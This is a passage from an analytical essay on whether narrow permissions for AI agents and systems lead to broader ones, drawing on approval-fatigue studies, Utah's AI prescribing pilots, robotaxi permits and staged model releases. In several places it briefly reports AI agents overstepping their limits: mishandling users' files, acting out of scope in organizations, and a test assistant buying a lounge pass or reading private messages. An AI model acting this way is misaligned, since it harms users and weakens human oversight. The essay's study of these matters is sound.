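| Longest turns (exceeded by 1 in 1,000) | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggested that this was partly because the number of users had doubled in about a month and partly because people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

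Anthropic interpreted the figures as a sign that users were coming to trust the agent more and supervise it differently. New users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

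The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it seems. An agent that never stops to ask for approval gives its user more to interrupt, and Anthropic acknowledged that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. The data also cover one company's products and mostly software work, where people can test the results before using them. Because the default was strict, users who changed it could only give the agent more freedom. Some may have wanted full auto-approve from the first day and taken a few weeks to find the setting.

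Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells the agent, and it used these findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

### Users who change and users who leave

A rise in the share of sessions with auto-approve doesn't by itself show that narrow permissions make users want wider ones, because the share can double without anyone changing their habits. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of users who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%.

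That example depends on a large difference in who stays. If 40 of the 80 stayed, the share would reach only a third, and four of those 40 would have to switch to bring it to 40%. So Anthropic's figures could also result from some people leaving and a few others changing their minds.

The users with 750 sessions were unusual. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. People who used an agent that much probably had more reason than most to avoid approving each action, even at the start.

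*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, also found large differences between people. It asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. This fits the idea that some people are more willing than others to let agents work alone. But the developers were surveyed only once, so the study can't rule out that some became more willing as they used agents.

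The best way to separate the two explanations is to follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% did not change.

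This increase can't come from cautious reviewers leaving, since the same people appear in both halves. A general rise in leniency is also unlikely to explain it, because approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over roughly the same period. But Yu and colleagues could not measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved. Reviewers still decided on each piece of code, so the study shows people becoming more lenient within A rather than moving to B.

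### Trust and fatigue

People may stop checking an agent because it has earned their trust or because they are tired of checking. Yu and colleagues thought fatigue better explained the behavior of their reviewers, who wrote about 22% fewer comments per review by the end. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), an analysis of what appear to be the same 400 reviewers, found that approval rose gradually. It also found no consistent change in four measures of the language in the reviewers' comments, so the evidence that they paid less attention is mixed.

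In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about the requests at first but "stopped caring" after many similar ones. Others said they trusted agents more because the tools had improved. Salerno and colleagues warned designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign that the user wants standing approval.

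Narrow permissions can create pressure for broader ones by tiring the user. A gun owner registers a gun once, but someone who approves an agent's actions has to keep doing it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Sessions in which the user seemed expert at the task had about 12 actions per instruction, compared with about five for novices. If the agent asked for approval of every action, users would spend the most time approving in the sessions where it did the most work.

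*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that auto-approval played a part in 80. It attributed this to users turning off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds in a session. The reports can't show how risky auto-approval is, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

If trust is the main cause, standing approval should increase after good results and decrease after bad ones. If fatigue is the main cause, fewer permission requests should reduce the demand for standing approval. Anthropic has since made a change that might reduce that demand. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check, rather than the user, now reviews most actions for many customers. People who only wanted fewer interruptions may no longer want full auto-approve. But the change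 also moved many users beyond A without their asking, so future increases in autonomy will be weaker evidence of what they wanted.

### People who prefer to be asked

Many people do not seem to want to give agents broad permissions. In Anthropic's data, more than half of experienced users' sessions may still have run without full auto-approve. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred an agent to ask each time.

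An experiment with people outside the software industry found an even stronger preference for being asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. One group of 35 first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10.

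Being asked for approval did not protect these users very well. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Users who had set rules approved 67% of the requests they saw for such actions. Users in another group, who had set no rules and had to review all 18 actions, approved only 40%. The comparison is imperfect because the users with rules saw only the requests that their rules sent to them, and Yan did not assign everyone at random. The sessions also lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money. Still, the results suggest that A can formally remain in place while the person approving pays less attention to the agent's requests.

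In the study of 400,000 sessions, users made on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. People might therefore also stop expanding an agent's permissions after giving it standing approval for the details of a task, and keep control of the task's goals. These averages don't measure whether people will keep that division as agents improve.

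### Few obstacles to the next step

The four routes by which a first step can make the next less likely mostly look weak here. **Settlement** needs at least two sides, and a person who uses an agent alone has nobody to bargain with. That person decides on both steps, gets most of the benefit and often bears much of the risk. The company that makes the agent influences these decisions somewhat through default settings, but it usually gains when people use the agent more.

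A bargain is more plausible inside an organization, where programmers want fewer interruptions and security staff want to protect customers' data. They might agree that an agent can act freely in an isolated copy of the system but never in the live one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Two-thirds of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned firm limits, a clear view of what the agent was doing, or a way to undo its mistakes.

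These answers resemble Volokh's argument that a secure right can make people more willing to accept a small restriction. Similarly, a firm limit on the worst outcomes may make people more willing to give an agent more freedom within that limit. Whether this counts as stability depends on which later step someone fears. The limit could keep an agent out of customer records and still lead to the agent doing far more work that nobody checks.

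Granting an agent narrow permissions can't be relied on to reduce demand for broader ones, because an agent's usefulness has no obvious limit. Someone who sees it fix a small error may next want it to fix ten overnight, which it can't do if it has to wait for approval. A narrow permission can therefore reveal further benefits and make the effort of supervision more obvious. This doesn't happen to everyone, since some people choose to keep being asked for approval.

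**A barred option** is also rare, because a user who sets a limit can easily remove it. Employers can make limits harder to remove by locking the settings. Anthropic lets administrators set a default for the whole organization or turn automated review off. An employee then needs an administrator's consent to give the agent more freedom, though the administrator can still give in to complaints.

People may not refuse an AI agent everything they say they would refuse. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full control over the computer. But in Yan's experiment, only ten of the 35 people who set rules chose "never" for private information, and 17 of the 23 who chose "ask" let the assistant read their private messages when it asked. The two studies had different participants, and the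 messages in Yan's experiment were imaginary, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone abandoned a limit they had stated.

### Retreat after a mistake

The remaining route is stronger opposition, which for a single user means revoking permissions after an accident. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), about 200 Americans imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share with other services. In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also requested data the task did not need.

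People became more cautious when the assistant made this mistake. The share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, and the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to about 79%. The first change may be partly due to the design, since people had fewer chances to choose "always share" in the questions with mistakes, but that would not explain the second. Still, people may have just been refusing the unnecessary data rather than losing trust in the assistant afterwards.

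Working developers who knew of accidents involving agents were no more cautious than those who didn't. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, most of these developers may only have read about an accident, and losing their own files might have a stronger effect.

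### Wider and narrower access in organizations

Surveys of organizations show that wide access is common, but not how it came about. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% could audit every action. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on a separate survey by the research firm EMA. If the 70% and 65% figures held for the same organizations, at least 35% would have let agents act without sign-off and also seen one exceed its intended scope.

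We can't tell whether an organization started with narrow permissions and widened them, gave broad access from the beginning, or kept broad access after an incident because the agent was useful. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reports that security chiefs have begun to limit agents with too much access. Those organizations may have moved from wide access to narrower access, the reverse of a slippery slope. Surveying the same organizations every six months about their agents' permissions, and their reasons for changing them, would be much more informative.

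### A test with randomly assigned defaults

An experiment could show whether starting with A leads to more standing approval. A company would randomly assign new users to an agent that asks about each action or to one that never asks unless they change the setting. It would then follow everyone for six months, including those who stopped using the agent. Here are some invented results:

| | Agent asks at first | Agent does not ask at first |
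|---|---|---|
| New users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Still using the agent after six months | 600 | 500 |
| With standing approval after six months | 240 | 400 |

In the first group, 24% of all users end up with standing approval, compared with 40% in the second. Starting with A would therefore have made B less likely than starting with an agent that never asks. The first group viewed alone still looks like a slippery slope, because standing approval rises from nothing to 40% of its remaining users. If only 150 users in the second group had standing approval, perhaps because the others had quit or changed the setting, starting with A would have made B more likely.

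The company could also vary how many requests people receive, to separate the effects of fatigue and trust, and record accidents, to see who takes permissions back afterward and for how long. The experiment should include work such as accounting or law, where mistakes are harder to spot than in software. Companies that make agents could run such a test far more easily than outside researchers, because they already collect much of this information and can change default settings for randomly chosen users.

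## Limited licences and restricted releases of AI systems

Like a user deciding what an agent may do, governments and AI developers can allow a narrow use of a system first (A) and decide about a wider one (B) later, but they decide for many people at once. Nobody has assigned such permissions at random, so the evidence comes from a handful of cases. The most informative are AI prescribing in Utah, driverless taxis, and models that developers first offered to a small group.

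### Prescription renewals in Utah

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive particular state rules for one company for a limited time and monitor the results. People often call such a program a regulatory sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field also has to sign the waiver.

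Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, asked for permission to let its AI renew prescriptions. The company and the state signed an agreement in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. It can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. A doctor approves each renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, reviews each one afterward for the next 1,000, and then checks 5–10% of renewals a month.

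In its proposal, Doctronic called renewals an "ideal starting point" and suggested that its AI could eventually handle a significant share of routine care, including the management of chronic conditions.

The service opened in January 2026, and doctors soon objected. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argued that even a small error rate can do harm at scale, as Fortune (2026) reported. On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgment, because patients may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

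The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also promised that review would loosen only after the company had shown consistent safety, and pointed out that the board's role was advisory.

The objections nevertheless affected the terms. On May 6, in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also wanted extra screening questions and regular doctor's visits for patients taking certain blood thinners, and stricter rules for steroids. Doctronic would have to delete a clause denying liability for malpractice. These were proposals, but all would have made A narrower or safer.

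The office advised against the strictest option, under which the AI could renew a prescription only if it had the patient's full health record or the patient agreed to a telehealth appointment. One reason was that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so many of the people the pilot was meant to help might not have an accessible record. Another was that laws in most states already let pharmacists give emergency refills using only the record of what a patient has been taking. The office called such laws a "pre-existing precedent" for renewing drugs with limited information. This is a small slippery slope of the kind Volokh described. Legislators who passed these laws to help patients who had run out of pills probably did not expect officials to cite the laws to defend AI prescribing.

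In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the licensing board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they were safe. It said that agreement between the AI and the doctors checking it does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone across real patients and situations, and that evaluations should also check whether the AI misses clinically important problems.

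### What the first pilot has found

The office reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits either. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gave more detail on the first five months:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information about the rest.
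- After a second doctor had looked at the disputed cases, at least one of the two had found the renewal appropriate in 97%.
- In the other 28% of cases the AI did not recommend renewal. Doctors agreed with 69% of these decisions and thought the rest too cautious.

The sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The company had previously advertised that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time, but that figure came from 500 urgent-care consultations, which are a different task.

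The absence of serious incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 250 patients used the service and none came to serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could still be about 1.2%, because

(1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so a rate that high would produce no cases about one time in twenty. In addition, doctors checked these renewals before any patient received the drug. A good record in the first stage therefore shows that the AI and a doctor are safe together, whereas the next stage depends on the AI being safe before a doctor has looked. The disagreements between the AI and the doctors are more useful for judging that.

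Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report from July carried by ABC News. In August the pilot was still in its first stage. Co-founder Matt Pavelle hoped to expand the drug list once the system had proved safe, and mentioned injectable diabetes drugs, which the company had left out as a precaution.

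### Scheduled and provoked expansion

Suppose Doctronic's 251st patient gets a renewal that no doctor has approved in advance. The state accepted this change in October 2025, before the AI had renewed any prescriptions under the pilot, so it is a **scheduled expansion**, one that was part of A from the start. A critic could call it a slippery slope because the safeguards are weaker than they were in January, but a **provoked expansion** requires a new decision that officials would have been less likely to make without A.

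Because Doctronic's agreement sets out the later stages, people who object to unsupervised AI prescribing can oppose those stages at the outset, without predicting how the first stage will change legislators' minds. If they accept the agreement because its first stage seems harmless, they have overlooked the later stages it includes.

A schedule can still leave officials a decision to make. Utah's officials promised to require consistent safety before each new stage, so reaching 250 patients should not be enough to start the next one. The schedule probably makes expansion easier anyway, because the company can point to an agreed plan and officials who want to stop have to explain why. If officials relax the safety requirement because people have grown used to the service, the earlier stages have provoked part of the expansion, even though it was in the plan.

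The result of inaction also matters. Canada's exclusion of mental illness from assisted dying will expire in 2027 unless Parliament acts, so inaction leads to B. Doctronic's permission lasts 12 months unless the state extends it, so inaction reverses A. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that such permissions last one to three years. According to the Better Utah Institute's machine-written summary, a 2026 bill would allow two one-year extensions instead of one. A longer trial could produce better evidence, but it would also give patients more time to become dependent on the service.

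The limits are easy to loosen or tighten. The office's director can approve changes to Doctronic's plan in writing, after consulting the licensing division. The office can also end the agreement at any time, and according to *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, no company has a right to take part.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah's next decision is a better candidate for provoked expansion. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from another company, Nolla Health, issues new prescriptions for acne. Doctronic's agreement had ruled out new prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) described ways in which the Nolla pilot is narrower. Its AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

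The two schedules are similar:

| Doctors' role | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review each one afterward | Next 1,000 patients | A second stage of 500 patients |
| Review a sample | 5–10% a month | Weekly |

At the same time, Utah approved pilots for August AI, which will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic-floor exercise plans. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) described the state as "doubling down" despite the controversy.

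Doctronic's pilot may well have made these approvals easier. Officials had a three-stage design they could reuse, and they had already withstood the licensing board's demand to stop the pilot. Two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also joined the experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Nolla's first stage involved fewer patients, which might mean that regulators had become more relaxed.

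But acne creams are also less dangerous than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list, which would justify a shorter first stage. Nolla applied separately, and the legislature had set up the office to consider requests from companies in any industry. Nolla could still have applied if Doctronic never had, and officials might have found its application an easier place to start. The 2024 law may therefore have been a more important first step than the first pilot.

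A decision to add injectable drugs to Doctronic's list would be clearer evidence of provoked expansion. The company and the task would be the same, the state would have to make a new decision, and the company would probably justify its request with results from the pilot. Even then, the expansion could be reasonable, because a trial is meant to make officials more willing to continue if it goes well and less willing if it goes badly. It would be worrying if the trial made them more willing regardless of the result.

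Utah faces few outside obstacles. It can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might be a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the agency had signaled it did not plan to intervene in the renewal program. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services permanently. Utah's example may have encouraged these lawmakers, but they may also have been responding to the same companies and shortage of doctors as Utah.

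### Robotaxis in California

California requires robotaxi companies to get a series of permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether cars can use public roads, first with a safety driver, then without one, and then as a commercial service. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company can carry passengers and charge them. Unlike the stages in Utah's agreements, companies must apply separately for each permit, so expansion was not scheduled in advance. The main decisions concerned Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors.

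| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | The DMV lets Waymo test cars without a driver |
| September 2021 | The DMV lets Cruise offer a driverless service in parts of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| June 2022 | The commission lets Cruise charge for driverless rides at night |
| August 2023 | The commission lets Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco |
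| October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| March 2024 | The commission lets Waymo expand into Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco |
| November 2025 | The DMV approves a much larger area for Waymo, reaching as far south as San Diego |

The companies asked for each expansion, and San Francisco officials opposed the one in August 2023. The city's fire department had recorded dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews. The commission approved the expansion three to one. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favour, acknowledged there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers, but believed the technology could make roads safer.

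On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, judging that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. The company stopped driverless operations across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

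The suspension reversed a permission that the commission had widened only ten weeks earlier. A permit system can therefore stop an expansion, at least when a company has a serious accident and loses regulators' trust. But the backlash was directed at one company rather than the technology. Less than five months after the suspension, the commission let Waymo expand over objections from local governments. California's cities can't refuse robotaxis themselves, much as Ontario's towns could not refuse wind turbines, and a 2024 bill to give cities more control failed. By April 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities.

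### Arizona, and places that refused

Arizona was much less restrictive. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey issued an order encouraging companies to test self-driving cars, and the state never required a series of permits like California's. When California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars in December 2016 because the company had no testing permit, Uber took them to Arizona. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Ducey suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. Waymo kept operating in the state.

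Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, but it could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. This suggests that California's permits slowed the expansion, although San Francisco's crowded, hilly streets were also harder for the cars. Robotaxis spread in Arizona without narrow permits, which suggests that such permits were not the main reason for the spread. Better technology and a company willing to spend billions of dollars are more likely explanations.

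Earlier permissions still helped Waymo argue for later ones. The company drove tens of millions of miles without a driver, reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had, and cited this record when seeking access to other cities. Waymo could not have collected the evidence without permission to operate somewhere, so permission in Phoenix probably made permission elsewhere more likely.

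New York lawmakers could see how California and Arizona had expanded robotaxi services, but they still declined to allow commercial services in their own state. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers' representatives had opposed it. Waymo had been testing in New York City since 2025 with a specialist behind the wheel, so a narrow permission for tests did not quickly lead to a commercial one. Lawmakers may still change their position.

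### Staged and restricted model releases

AI developers have also released powerful models in stages. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

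OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months. It had planned to release the model in stages if the company learned nothing alarming. Competition had also begun to make the restriction pointless. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. The small version of GPT-2 helped researchers study the technology, but a full-sized copy was likely anyway, because OpenAI had published its method and training was getting cheaper.

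Anthropic imposed a stricter limit on Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, among them Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool.

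Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available, but it wanted to offer models of similar ability to everyone eventually. It planned to test safeguards against dangerous requests on a less capable model first. The company therefore restricted one model while expecting the same abilities to spread, so people who feared public access to them had no promise that they would stay restricted.

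OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, is almost certainly at least as capable overall as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, although the two may differ in how readily they help with hacking. Mythos Preview's restricted release probably did little to cause this. OpenAI and other companies were already building stronger models and would have wanted to sell them whatever Anthropic did. If the restriction affected the timing at all, news of the model's abilities could have sped up rival releases by encouraging companies to match it, or delayed them by persuading some companies to add safeguards first.

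Restricting a model to partners who use it to find and fix flaws can succeed without making the next policy step less likely. Even if attackers would get a comparable model after eight months, the repairs made in that time still help. The number of important flaws the partners fixed is a better measure of success than how long the model remained restricted.

### A model that stayed restricted

OpenAI's Voice Engine stayed in limited release for longer than many people expected. The model can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI described it in March 2024 and gave access to a small group of partners, who had to get consent from the people whose voices they copied. The company cited the risk of impersonation, especially in an election year. A year later it had still not made the model generally available.

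But the limit did little to prevent voice cloning, because the company ElevenLabs had sold a similar service to the public since 2023. OpenAI may have found it easier to hold back because customers could go elsewhere, which lowered the demand on OpenAI without lowering demand for the technology. The limit lasted if B is a general release by OpenAI, but if B is public access to convincing copies of people's voices, it happened before A.

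### Separating the first step from other causes

In most of these cases, the technology improved and competitors appeared while the first step was in place, so the wider step might have happened without it. The clearest evidence comes from developers or places that reached the wider step without the same first step. The Brown students built their own version of the full GPT-2 without access to OpenAI's, and robotaxis spread in Arizona without California's sequence of permits. In both cases, the first step was probably not the main cause of the wider one.

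Utah has no such comparison yet. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies. Utah's first pilot will look less important if those states approve new prescriptions by AI without trying renewals first, and more important if they wait for its results and then copy it, even though the later approvals would be in other states. Officials could help by recording their reasons for each approval, because one that relies on Doctronic's results would be better evidence that the pilot led to expansion than one that relies on a new system's own tests.

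The table compares the cases with the four routes by which a first step can make the next less likely. It describes the Utah pilots as of autumn 2026.

| Case | Settlement | Lower demand | Barred option | Stronger opposition | Outcome and likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's renewals | Weak: the state and the licensing board formed a working group | No: the company wants to add drugs | Weak: officials can change the terms | Yes: officials proposed tighter terms | Still in its first stage in August; later stages are scheduled |
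| Nolla's acne prescriptions | No | Too early to judge | Weak: federal law may apply | Too early to judge | New permission; the 2024 law and the first pilot may both have helped |
| Cruise in California | No | No | No | Yes, after a serious injury | Regulators suspended the permits, and the business later closed |
| Waymo in California and Arizona | No | No | No: California required new permits but kept granting them | Yes, but local opponents mostly lost | Expansion, mainly because of better technology, with help from its safety record |
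| GPT-2 | No | No | No | Little | Full release after nine months, partly scheduled; others could copy it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | No | Weak: Anthropic set the limit itself | Little | Models that are probably comparable reached the public, mainly because of competition |
| Voice Engine | No | Perhaps: customers could use rivals | Weak: OpenAI set the limit itself | Little | No general release for at least a year, but similar products were already on sale |
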